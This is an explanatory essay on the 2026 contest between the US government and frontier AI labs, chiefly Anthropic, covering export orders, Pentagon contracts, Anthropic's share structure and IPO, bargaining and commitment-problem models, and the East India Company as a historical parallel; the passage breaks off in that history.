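# State Power, Corporate Power and the Gains from AI

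## What governments and AI firms are contesting, and what each side holds

A few private companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and governments increasingly want to decide how people use those models and who profits from them. Governments already buy the products, tax the companies and restrict exports of the hardware. In 2026 the United States went further, with an order that forced a company to withdraw two of its models. The companies want to set terms for their customers, including governments. Researchers on AI governance follow this contest partly because they worry about *power concentration*, in which a small group comes to hold most political, economic or military power and few others can check it. That group might be in a government, a company or both.

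The central question is whether an elected government or "unelected private companies" should have more power over advanced AI. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, called for a public debate on it at the end of February 2026, according to The Strategist's *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry*. OpenAI had just agreed to supply the Pentagon, which had fallen out with OpenAI's rival Anthropic over military uses of AI. Answering questions on X, Altman conceded that the agreement "was definitely rushed" and said he had hoped to calm a quarrel that might otherwise damage the whole industry, Fortune (2026) reported.

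His own answer was the government. The prospect of AI companies behaving as though they outranked the state left him "terrified", as he wrote in a reply that appears in Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026). A few days later he repeated the point to investors, and the obvious retort became a headline: Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says ‘Government Should Be More Powerful Than Corporations.’ Which Government?*

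The best argument for the government's side is legitimacy. A democratic state exists to serve all its people and answers to them, while a company competes in a market and owes its investors a return. The Strategist considers "you make it, we decide how to use it" a defensible position for a military under civilian oversight today, but argues that it will stop working once AI is used throughout security and civil life, because a government will then be unable to remain just a customer and occasional regulator. The argument for the companies is that an elected government can use AI against the people who elected it, and a supplier who refuses may be one of the few obstacles in its way. Semafor attributes roughly this view to Anthropic. Altman's position is closer to this view than it first sounds, because in the same session he promised that OpenAI would not carry out mass surveillance even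 if it became legal, which means the company keeps a veto.

### Money, capability and authority

Altman asked about "power", which here covers the money AI earns, the capabilities it gives (such as finding flaws in software or sifting intelligence), and the authority to decide how anyone uses it. Together these are the *gains from AI*, and a party can win one without the others. Disputes that seem to be about power in general are often about only one of these gains.

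In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department issued an order using export controls, the laws that restrict what companies may supply abroad, against Anthropic's Mythos model and its public version, Fable. Officials feared that users could get around the models' guardrails, the built-in limits on what they will do. Anthropic called the action overblown and said it had no basis in technical fact. It still pulled both models and released them widely only after the two sides had settled the matter, according to Gold's *‘It feels like early COVID’*. The government exercised its authority but took no share of Anthropic's revenue and acquired none of its technology. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports an earlier, narrower disagreement, in which the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to let about 120 companies use Mythos instead of about 50. Neither side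 disputed who owned the model or who would collect the fees.

A government can also use an AI model's capabilities without controlling the model. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's Mythos while the Pentagon was treating the company as a security risk for refusing its terms. The agency had access to Mythos but did not hold its *model weights*, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, while a customer with only access depends on the supplier to keep providing it.

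Even within a company, economic rights and voting power can be held separately. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes one class of stock, held mainly by strategic business partners, that has the same economic rights as ordinary shares but no votes. Another class consists of a single share, held by a company the co-founders organised, that has no economic rights but carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

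The same distinction separates two meanings of "nationalisation". In *hard nationalisation*, a government takes ownership of a firm or its assets. On paper, this would transfer money, capability and authority together, but staff could resign and take their skills with them. *Soft nationalisation* transfers only authority. The firm stays privately owned, while rules, contracts and pressure give the government increasing control over its decisions.

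### The parties

A *frontier lab* is a company or unit that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. American examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Labs need *compute*, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run models, and most of them depend on other companies for it. Nvidia designs the leading chips. Cloud companies rent out data centres and also bring in customers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which also compete with it. The firms are therefore not one party, and OpenAI signed with the Pentagon just when Anthropic would not.

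It also matters who decides within a firm. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must legally weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects alongside its stockholders' profit. An independent trust, whose members have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board, and the seven founders control most other votes. After reading the company's filing closely, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders will largely run the company for as long as they stay and that, together with the employees, they can overrule the trust.

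The American government is more divided than any firm. The Commerce Department holds many of the strongest instruments, including the bureau that runs export controls and a small centre that tests AI models. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy has no comparable regulatory powers, but *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reports that it competes with Commerce to set the agenda. A White House spokesperson called that account "fake news". The disagreements are about policy as well as authority. A later article, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026), describes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, as quietly encouraging some oversight. The Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, and the outside adviser David Sacks are wary of new regulation, which they fear could slow development or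 reduce competition.

In October 2026 the president tried to impose order by putting Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the White House's AI portfolio (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). A month later, officials at the Commerce testing centre were informally reporting to a White House office at the administration's request, which raised doubts about the centre's independence, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). Congress has passed no general AI law. The courts are independent of both sides, and in August 2026 a federal judge ruled for Anthropic in one of its cases against the administration.

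### How the two sides strengthen and weaken each other

Singh and Reuel (2025) argue in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* that governments and AI firms can strengthen as well as weaken each other, though people often describe the relationship as a struggle in which one side's gain is the other's loss. They define power as the ability of a state or an AI firm to influence, constrain or enable what the other does. In plainer terms, *state power* is a government's ability to get its way through law, force, taxation, spending and control of borders. *Corporate power* is a firm's ability to get its way through money, technology, expertise and other people's dependence on its products. Either side's actions can add to the other's power or subtract from it, which gives four cases. Singh and Reuel list political, economic and technical means for each case, and the table shows a selection.

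| Who acts | Actions that strengthen the other side | Actions that weaken the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Subsidies, lenient rules, shelter from antitrust cases, priority access to chips and energy | Fines, antitrust cases, export controls, compulsory audits, denial of energy or cloud resources |
| Firm | Compliance with the law, surveillance and military tools, jobs and growth | Threats to relocate, lobbying for weaker rules, secrecy about models, refusal of orders |

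The United States after January 2025 is an example of a government that strengthens AI firms. President Trump repealed his predecessor's AI safety order and promoted Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX to put up to $500 billion into American data centres by 2029. The money is mainly private, so the state contributed permission and endorsement. The European Union, by contrast, restricts firms. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess the risks they create and submit to outside audits, with fines of up to 6% of annual turnover, and its AI Act bans some uses of AI outright.

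Singh and Reuel use the Chinese company DeepSeek as their example of a firm that strengthens a state. Its models censor discussion of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, as Chinese rules require, and Chinese agencies have built them into government services and surveillance systems. Their example of a firm that weakens a state is Meta, whose platforms Russian operatives used to interfere in the 2016 American election. This is the least convincing of their four examples, because the Russian government did the interfering and Meta provided the means. Singh and Reuel acknowledge that they cannot distinguish a company that undermines a state on purpose from one that outsiders exploit. Meta's platforms also weakened the Russian government by carrying dissent, until Russia banned Facebook and Instagram in 2022. A lab that rejects a government's terms fits the category better.

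These cases suggest two working definitions. A government and a firm *align* when the actions of one strengthen the other, and *conflict* when they weaken it. (AI researchers use "alignment" differently, to mean making models behave as people intend.) Both definitions concern effects, so friendly speeches do not count as alignment, and a firm that obeys a law while complaining about it still strengthens the state.

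A government and a firm can cooperate and fight in the same week. On 2 September 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic and the government were "in tune together". The next day Michael posted that the company "is still a designated supply chain risk" at the Pentagon. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reports both statements, along with evidence that other agencies were buying Anthropic's Claude models as usual: the Energy Department's top technology official said "everybody wants" Claude, and the Federal Communications Commission had ordered it in May and July. This is partly because "the government" is made up of several bodies with different aims. It is more because money, capability and authority are separate issues, so an agency can badly want the capability and still fight over who sets the terms.

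The framework is weakest at handling change over time. Singh and Reuel concede that it captures only first effects. A firm that runs a state's surveillance system strengthens that state today but may leave it dependent on the firm ten years later. Singh and Reuel also offer no measure of how much power shifts, so the framework can classify events but cannot show which side is ahead. Judging that requires looking at what each side holds.

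### What the firms hold

Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* reports that the US government put about $3.3 billion into AI research and development outside defence in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, a ratio of about 33 to 1. This somewhat overstates the gap in research money, because the public figure leaves out military research and "investment" covers more than research. But the private figure is already old. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, reports that Anthropic alone has committed about $900 billion to computing power and infrastructure over the coming years, including $70 billion within twelve months, which is about twenty times the federal civilian research figure.

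Compute is harder to assign to one side. By Segal's figures, in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's capacity in GPU clusters, the large groups of linked chips that train AI models, and China had 15%. These shares are by country and don't show who owns the capacity. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, observes that a few firms, located in a few jurisdictions, control computing power, cloud services, model development and deployment. This concentration gives the firms leverage over everyone who needs compute, and gives the few governments that host them leverage over the firms.

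Anthropic's revenue has grown at a speed with few precedents, reaching $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, against $1.2 billion a year earlier. The company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for those six months, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge for the increased value of convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares. Its operating loss was $693 million. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, more than in the previous two quarters combined, but $5 billion of short-term compute turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). By Mowshowitz's count, the company had $131 billion on hand in October. Its commitments are nearly $900 billion, so it depends on continued sales and investors' patience, which makes its spending plans a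 source of weakness as well as strength.

On 19 November 2026 Anthropic became the first major AI lab to list on a stock exchange. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised about $81 billion, the largest flotation on record. That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The shares opened at $111.50, taking the value to $2.01 trillion around midday, and closed at $97.17, or roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). By comparison, Apple was worth $5.1 trillion, Microsoft $3.8 trillion, Nvidia $3.6 trillion and SpaceX about $1.95 trillion. Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) puts Anthropic's value at the same closing price $450 billion lower. The two valuations must be based on different share counts, about 18 billion and 13.4 billion.

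The scarcest resource may be people who understand the models. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September. By Gold's account, the Commerce Department's testing centre had a staff of roughly 30 and less than $15 million a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged more than ten times that sum per day. The staffing comparison is rough, since Anthropic's headcount includes salespeople and lawyers, and the National Security Agency also has experts. The British AI Security Institute has about three times the American centre's staff. Pay explains much of the gap between companies and governments. In testimony on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that investors' hopes of enormous profits let the companies offer far higher salaries, and that correcting the imbalance would take a long time. He added that the companies no longer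 publish most of their research, as they once did, which makes it harder for outsiders to check their systems.

### Why a market value is not a GDP

Comparing a technology company's market value with a country's gross domestic product (GDP) is a misleading way to show the company's size, because the two measure different things. GDP is a flow, the value of what a country produces in one year, while market value is a stock, the price today of a claim on all the profits that investors expect the company ever to make. Commentators often make this comparison, including Singh and Reuel, who note that Google, Amazon and OpenAI have valuations above the GDP of many small countries.

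A textbook formula makes the difference visible. If a company will earn profit *P* next year, if investors expect that profit to grow at a steady rate *g*, and if they require a yearly return *r* that is higher than *g*, then

value = *P* / (*r* − *g*).

Suppose a company has a profit of $50 billion, a required return of 8% and expected growth of 5%. Its value is 50 / 0.03, or about $1.67 trillion, more than thirty times its annual profit. If investors come to expect growth of 4% instead, the value drops to $1.25 trillion, although the company's present business hasn't changed. Anthropic's value showed this kind of volatility on its first day of trading, when it fell by about $260 billion between midday and the close, whereas no country's annual output falls by that much in an afternoon.

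GDP is a flow, so comparing it with a company's revenue would be fairer than comparing it with market value. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.3 billion, about a fiftieth of its market value at the end of its first trading day. Even revenue overstates a company's size relative to a country's, because GDP counts only value added, while a lab's revenue includes what it pays suppliers for chips and electricity. Singh and Reuel suggest revenue relative to GDP as an indicator for future research, but value added, roughly wages plus profits, would be better.

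A bigger problem than the units is that market value does not give a company the powers of a government. A high share price helps a company sell new shares, buy rivals with its own stock and pay staff in equity. But the company cannot spend its market value, and it cannot tax or imprison anyone or forbid a competitor to trade. Even a poor country's government can do those last three things within its borders. Governments can also change a company's market value. Ortutay lists a possible regulatory crackdown by the next Congress among the worries about Anthropic's flotation.

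### What the state holds

Every other instrument of the state is backed by courts that can order a company to comply and officials who can enforce the order. Most of what a government does to an AI firm never reaches a court or requires enforcement. The Commerce Department's order in June worked without seizing anything, because defying export law exposes a company to penalties too serious to ignore.

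Governments can also exert this power from a distance by controlling chips. Chesterman takes American restrictions on advanced semiconductors as proof that Washington can limit who is able to build frontier systems. He also shows how quickly such power can lapse when a new administration takes office. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended controls to the weights of some advanced models, but the next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it.

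Electricity also gives governments leverage over AI firms. Singh and Reuel cite an International Energy Agency projection that data centres will use about 945 terawatt-hours a year worldwide by 2030, more than double the earlier level. They suggest that a state could force a firm to comply by threatening to cut it off from the grid. This is plausible where the state owns the grid, but in the United States private utilities own much of it, and the government's practical power lies more in permits, which are often local. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, told reporters in September 2026 that data centres are ultimately a "community decision".

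Governments are also large customers, though this gives them less leverage than their size suggests. According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon announced in June 2026 that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and would no longer rely on a single provider. Anthropic's revenue still rose the following quarter, though more slowly than before. The indirect effect may be larger. Simona Grossi, a law professor who filed a brief in support of Anthropic, told FedScoop that other companies might avoid doing business with Anthropic for fear of becoming the administration's next target. Governments also have knowledge that firms lack, and only they can properly test whether a model knows classified information and might leak it, as the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Gold.

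In an influential 2021 article in *Foreign Affairs*, the political analyst Ian Bremmer argued that the big technology companies had become geopolitical powers themselves, which "exercise a form of sovereignty" over digital space beyond regulators' reach. Segal largely agrees, adding that labs could set technical standards that pre-empt regulation, or cut a weaker state off from data, compute or models in a dispute over tax or content. Chesterman instead argues that states keep formidable powers to coerce and regulate, while firms make the most important decisions about the technology: what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it.

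The events of 2026 support Chesterman's version in the case of the United States. A company that can cut off a customer is powerful, but Anthropic withdrew its flagship models when a single department told it to. Bremmer's claim is much stronger for a country that hosts no frontier lab and no large share of the world's compute. Such a country can fine a lab or ban its products, but it cannot force the lab to supply it, and it has no domestic replacement if the lab leaves.

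## How a government and a firm bargain, and when bargaining fails

A country that cannot replace a lab's models is in a weak bargaining position, because it loses a great deal if the lab refuses to supply them. A party's *outside option* is what it gets if bargaining fails. A firm might sell to other customers or build in another country. A government might buy from a rival lab, develop its own model or do without. Neither side will accept a deal that leaves it worse off than no deal, so these alternatives limit what each can demand, however large or rich it is.

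### How outside options divide the gains

Suppose a firm and a state can create a joint value *S* by cooperating. Without a deal, the firm would get *f* and the state would get *g*. Cooperation is worthwhile if *S* is larger than *f* + *g*, and the difference, *S* − *f* − *g*, is the surplus. In the standard account, each side receives its outside option plus half the surplus:

firm's share = *f* + (*S* − *f* − *g*)/2

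state's share = *g* + (*S* − *f* − *g*)/2

The table applies the formula to invented numbers, with a joint value of 100 throughout.

| Situation | *f* | *g* | Surplus | Firm gets | State gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm has not built anything yet | 30 | 20 | 50 | 55 | 45 |
| The firm has built data centres that it cannot move | 10 | 20 | 70 | 45 | 55 |
| The state has come to depend on the firm | 30 | 5 | 65 | 62.5 | 37.5 |

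At the start the firm gets its outside option of 30 plus half of the surplus of 50, which is 55. After it has built data centres, walking away would mean abandoning them, so its outside option falls to 10 and its share to 45. If instead the state comes to depend on the firm's models, the state's outside option falls to 5 and the firm gets 62.5. Each one-point fall in a side's outside option makes the surplus one point larger, but the dependent side gets half a point less and the other side half a point more.

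The even split assumes equally patient and skilful negotiators. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) starts from a more unequal case, in which one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. That side offers the other no more than its outside option and keeps the whole surplus. A government that can set terms by law is closer to the position of the side making the offer than a government that has to buy on the market.

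In February 2026 the Pentagon was in the weak position that the table's last row describes. Claude was then the only model available in the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). The Pentagon then worked to improve its outside option, and by 1 May it had agreements with eight other companies to run their AI on classified networks (DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic*, 2026). Newer suppliers said that their approval for secret data now took less than three months, down from 18 months or longer (KSL's *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic*). The aim was to prevent "AI vendor lock", according to a Pentagon release quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*.

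A contract with a second supplier does not make the two suppliers interchangeable. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that the hardest part of removing Claude is rewiring everything engineers built around it. Dawn reports that Pentagon staff and contractors told Reuters they considered Anthropic's tools better than the alternatives. The work of switching and the loss of quality both reduce *g*, and a count of suppliers measures neither.

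### The obsolescing bargain

Governments gained leverage from immovable investments long before data centres. The economist Raymond Vernon described the pattern in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), and scholars call it the *obsolescing bargain*. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) sets out the steps. A foreign company can choose among several countries, so a host government offers it generous terms. The company then sinks money into a mine or an oilfield that it can't move, which gives the government leverage. Meanwhile, local firms learn to do the same work, and the government comes to resent the company's profits, especially if they are larger than anyone expected. The government then raises taxes or, in extreme cases, takes the assets.

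Vernon's model fitted the nationalisations of the early 1970s well, but it has done badly since. Countries almost stopped nationalising foreign subsidiaries after the mid-1970s, which, Andersson notes, seems to contradict the model. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, used data on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. He found that bargaining power explained the outcomes but did not shift steadily towards the hosts the way it had in mining and oil. Host governments could gain power where technology was mature and production was not globally integrated. Where technology kept changing, companies lost bargaining power very slowly and could even gain it. Eden and colleagues explain that a host stays dependent on a company that keeps bringing new technology.

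An AI company's data centres resemble a mine, while its models, which it replaces every few months, resemble the fast-changing industries in Kobrin's data. So governments should gain leverage over buildings and electricity sooner than over models. Virginia, which hosts roughly 35% of American data centres, provided a test of this prediction in 2026.

Since 2010 Virginia has exempted data-centre equipment from sales tax, and it promised to keep doing so until 2035. The law firm DLA Piper (2026), which sets out the industry's case, reports that companies invested more than $80 billion there in two years and that state reviewers attribute at least 90% of that investment to the exemption. The companies had long defended their tax break by threatening to build elsewhere, but by 2026 that threat had weakened because other states were considering restrictions or moratoriums (Aton 2026, *Virginia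 Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*). Virginia's Senate tried to end the exemption eight years early. The governor and the House of Delegates resisted, arguing that this would amount to breaking a contract.

In June the legislature kept the exemption but added a tax of $0.011 per kilowatt-hour on the electricity that data centres use. Andrews (2026), in *Virginia budget with data center tax moves to Spanberger’s desk*, reports that the tax lasts two years and can raise no more than $600 million a year, which it would reach at about 55 billion kilowatt-hours. Estimates of the exemption's value range from $1.3 billion to nearly $2 billion a year, so the companies still receive at least twice what they pay in the new tax.

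The bargain therefore obsolesced only in part, and Vernon's mechanism explains only some of the change. The companies had weaker outside options partly because they couldn't move their buildings and partly because fewer places wanted new ones. Brookings' *Turning the data center boom into long-term local prosperity* (2026) finds that competition for large sites, grid connections and permits gives regions more leverage even before construction. The governor of Washington State has proposed ending its last tax break for *new* data centres (Robinson 2026, *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks in $25 Million Boost*). Nobody has sunk money into those yet, but the state sees less need to bid for them. Fixed assets are also exposed to dangers that no host government controls. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to the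 NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Big Tech’s Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026).

Staff are far more mobile. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier lab, writes that researchers can change labs at will because California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements, and that many of the best are too rich for pay to hold them. Model weights are files, which a company could copy abroad quickly if the law allowed it. They also lose value fast: in jhallard's scenario, a model that the government has forced out of a lab is behind the best closed models within three months.

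How mobile an asset is depends on which government is bargaining. Researchers and model weights can move easily from Virginia to Ohio, but leaving the United States is much harder. Many labs also rent their compute, so the data centers a government could threaten may belong to a cloud company. The lab can still find it hard to leave, because it owes rent for years ahead.

### Why rational parties still fight

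The formula implies that a firm and a state should always reach a deal when there is a surplus to share. In practice they sue, blacklist and threaten each other, which uses up some of what they are fighting over. They could do better by agreeing at the outset to the terms the fight would produce. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, raised the same puzzle about wars between states and found two convincing answers that do not assume anyone is foolish.

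One reason bargaining fails is that each side has private information about its own strength and gains by exaggerating that strength. Before their war in 1904, Russia was confident of beating Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan knew better how well its army had prepared, but Russia had no reason to take its word, and explaining the plan would have spoiled it. Similarly, a lab knows better than officials what its unreleased models can do and how many of its researchers would resign under coercion, while officials know better how far they will go. "We're dead serious," a senior Pentagon official told Axios in February about the threat to cut Anthropic off, but a bluffing official would have said the same. Carrying out the threat is more convincing, but it is the outcome both sides wanted to avoid.

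Fearon's other answer is the *commitment problem*, in which a deal that both sides would prefer collapses because one side cannot bind itself to keep it later. Powell considers this the better explanation for long conflicts, since after years of fighting the opponents know each other's strength well. A two-year example, again with invented numbers, shows how the problem arises.

A lab's technology is worth 100 in each of two years. The state can seize it now, but seizure destroys a share *c* of the value in both years, so the state gets 200(1 − *c*). If the state waits, the lab grows stronger, and in year two the state can secure only 10. To persuade the state to wait, the lab can offer at most the full 100 from year one plus that 10, or 110 in total. The state therefore seizes when 200(1 − *c*) is more than 110, that is, when *c* is below 0.45.

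At *c* = 0.4 the state seizes, gets 120 and destroys 80. If the lab could bind itself to give the state 20 in year two, the state would get the same 120 without seizing, and the lab would keep the other 80. The lab would gladly make that promise, but the state knows in advance that the lab can limit the state to 10 once year two arrives.

Powell's general condition is that fighting breaks out when power shifts within one period by more than the surplus that peace would save. Here the lab can secure nothing in year one but 90 in year two, a shift larger than the 80 that peace would save. If the shift were slower, so that the state could still secure 30 in year two, waiting would be worth 130 to the state and it would leave the lab alone.

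Unlike states at war, a lab and its own government have a court above them, but the court's help is limited. It can enforce a price, but it can hardly enforce a promise that every future model will behave as the customer wishes. In September 2026 a federal appeals court let the Pentagon go on treating Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority accepted that the Pentagon reasonably feared the company might alter Claude to block uses that the Pentagon believed its contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic disagrees with the ruling and points out that another federal court found a parallel designation unlawful. Governments also have trouble binding themselves. Powell lists one Congress's inability to bind the next as a cause of commitment problems, and Virginia's Senate tried to end in 2027 what an earlier legislature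 had promised until 2035.

The most important number in the example is therefore *c*, how much a seizure would destroy, and jhallard's essay in effect argues that it is very high for a frontier lab. Much of what makes a lab good is know-how that nobody has written down. Under coercion, staff would work more slowly and some would leave. Investors would then value the company less, it would struggle more to pay for the compute it had ordered, and the government would end up controlling a lab that had fallen behind. This is plausible for hard nationalisation but much less so for soft nationalisation, since the Commerce Department's order in June left Anthropic's staff and data centres where they were. If *c* is low for orders and high for seizures, governments should prefer orders.

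Timing can also work in the state's favour. jhallard expects labs to automate more of their own research, which would make them less dependent on staff who can quit and so easier for the state to control. A state that expects this has a reason to wait, while the firm is under pressure to act early.

A government may also fight a firm for two other reasons. The first is the advantage of surprise, since announcing a seizure in advance gives researchers time to leave. Fearon shows that an advantage in moving first narrows the range of stable deals. The second, which Powell adds, is the continuing cost of deterrence. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the permanent expense of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war. Similarly, a government that has to maintain spare suppliers indefinitely, in case one refuses to serve it, could decide that controlling one supplier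 is cheaper.

Commitment problems have remedies. In *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, Thomas and Worrall study a host country that could profit now by taking an investor's assets but gains in the long run from good relations. The host keeps its word if the future matters enough. Firms can also make breaking a promise more damaging for a government. Eden and colleagues report that when Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott had built alliances inside and outside the country and received nearly full compensation. Anaconda, which had no allies in Chile, received nothing. A government, in turn, might bind a firm by taking a share of its equity.

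Repeated dealing no longer sustains cooperation if one round can settle everything. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but cannot trust each other, because whoever is shot in the back gets no chance to retaliate. If officials believe that a lab's next model will put the lab permanently beyond their control, they will take little reassurance from its record of keeping promises.

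### How a foreign rival changes the sums

A foreign rival raises the value of cooperation. Suppose that competition with China makes a deal between an American lab and its government worth 120 instead of 100. With the original outside options of 30 and 20, the firm's share rises from 55 to 65 and the state's from 45 to 55. But the rival also makes a firm's refusal more harmful to the state, because a state without the best models may fall behind. If this cuts the state's outside option from 20 to 10, the firm gets 70 and the state 50.

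The firm gains from both changes, which gives it a reason to invoke China when it lobbies. The state gains from the higher value of cooperation but loses from its weaker outside option, and it would end up with less than its original 45 if its outside option fell by more than the value of cooperation rose. Its rise to 50 doesn't mean that rivalry is good for it, because part of the deal's value now comes from avoiding a loss. An American lab could hardly threaten to work for China instead, so the firm's outside option stays at 30. For a third country that can buy from both American and Chinese suppliers, rivalry raises *g* and strengthens the government.

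A rival also changes the seizure example. By jhallard's estimate, American labs were about seven months ahead of Chinese ones in early 2026, so a takeover that disrupted a leading lab for half a year would use up most of the lead. That raises *c* and makes seizure less attractive. But a state facing a rival may also think that it can secure nothing in year two. Waiting is then worth 100, and the state seizes whenever *c* is below 0.5 instead of 0.45. jhallard argues that the damage to the lead should outweigh this added temptation to seize, since Washington spends heavily on chip controls to protect that lead, but also says that the political incentives favour acting now.

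### Divided parties, uncertain stakes and indivisible authority

The formula treats the firm and the state as single actors, an assumption that Fearon makes openly. Powell relaxes it and finds another cause of conflict. A faction in power may choose a fight that makes its country poorer if winning would improve its chances of staying in office, because it prefers a large share of a smaller total. In Virginia, Democrats held the Senate, the House and the governor's office, yet the quarrel over data centres, which the House speaker called "a civil war among Democrats", almost shut down the state government. The president had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but military and intelligence agencies were still using them for daily work in May, the Miami Herald reports. Firms are divided too, since executives can sign an agreement that their researchers then carry out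 slowly or not at all.

The parties also rarely know how much money will be at stake when they make a deal. Virginia's tax exemption for data centers at first cost the state about $1.4 million in revenue and now costs an estimated $1.9 billion a year, the president of the state Senate told Broadband Breakfast (*Virginia Lawmakers Strike Data Center Tax Deal After Budget Standoff*, 2026). Ohio expected its tax break to cost $136 million in the 2025 fiscal year. It cost nearly $1.6 billion in 2025, and the state has suspended it, according to Seattle DJC's *Ohio suspends tax break for data centers as tech firms face pressure* (2026). Deals made this early are likely to seem unfair to one side later.

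Mistaken confidence can eliminate the surplus. Suppose a dispute is worth 100, a lawsuit costs each side 10, and each side believes it has a 70% chance of winning. Each expects to gain 60 by going to court and won't settle for less, but their demands total 120 and there is only 100 to share. Anthropic won one of its two cases and lost the other by a single vote, which shows how hard such odds are to judge.

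Authority is harder to divide than money. A firm and a state can split revenue 55 to 45, but they must either allow a model to pilot an armed drone or forbid it. Fearon accepts that some issues could in principle rule out compromise, such as which prince sits on a throne, but he doubts that this explains many wars, because the parties can usually trade one issue for another. Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is really another commitment problem. If two sides have even odds of winning an indivisible prize worth 100, and fighting would destroy a fifth of it, each can expect 40 from a fight and 50 from a coin toss. Both should prefer the coin toss, but they can't settle the dispute that way because the loser would not accept the result.

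Parties can divide authority over AI by listing forbidden uses, setting a time limit or naming an arbiter. The Pentagon objected to the burden of negotiating such terms. Officials told Axios that they could not argue with a supplier over individual uses, and the Miami Herald reported that the military wanted all firms to accept a single standard. Precedent probably matters too, because a concession to one lab would encourage the others to ask for the same. Fearon notes that states sometimes fight for a similar reason, to avoid a reputation for giving in.

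Authority also affects the next round of bargaining, much as a strategic hill affects the next battle. Fearon found that two sides can make a long series of concessions over such territory without fighting, provided that each one shifts the balance only slightly. A concession that shifts it a great deal can lead to a fight. In Powell's version, if fighting would destroy a fifth of the value, a concession is sure to cause a fight only if it changes the chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points. Letting a government test a model is a small concession, but handing over the weights is a large one because the lab could then withhold only its future models. Labs should therefore concede access, as Anthropic did to the National Security Agency, long before they give up weights.

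## What earlier contests between states and powerful companies show

In 1765 the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II gave the English East India Company, which had defeated his forces at Buxar the year before, the right to collect taxes in Bengal, one of the richest provinces in India. The company spent the taxes on soldiers, who conquered more land to tax, and the emperor's successors never managed to take the right back. The British government eventually took India from the company, but only 85 years after its first serious attempt to regulate the company.

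### The East India Company

Queen Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly of English trade with Asia. By the late 1760s it also had an army and a province's revenue, and British ministers wanted a share. From 1767 Parliament made the company pay £400,000 a year, but it could not keep up the payments. Its military costs rose, a famine in 1769 and 1770 killed more than a million people in Bengal while the company went on collecting taxes, and a credit crisis in London in 1772 left it unable to pay its debts.

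Parliament rescued the East India Company in 1773 with a loan of £1.4 million and attached conditions in the Regulating Act. The company had to limit its dividends until it repaid the loan, show ministers its letters on revenue and military affairs, and accept a governor-general and a council of four in Bengal. Ministers still could not give the company orders. A tougher bill failed in 1783, after the company campaigned against it and King George III pressed the House of Lords to reject it. Pitt's India Act of 1784 was a compromise that let a government Board of Control direct the company's political, military and tax decisions, while the company kept its trade, the right to appoint its own staff, and most of the money.

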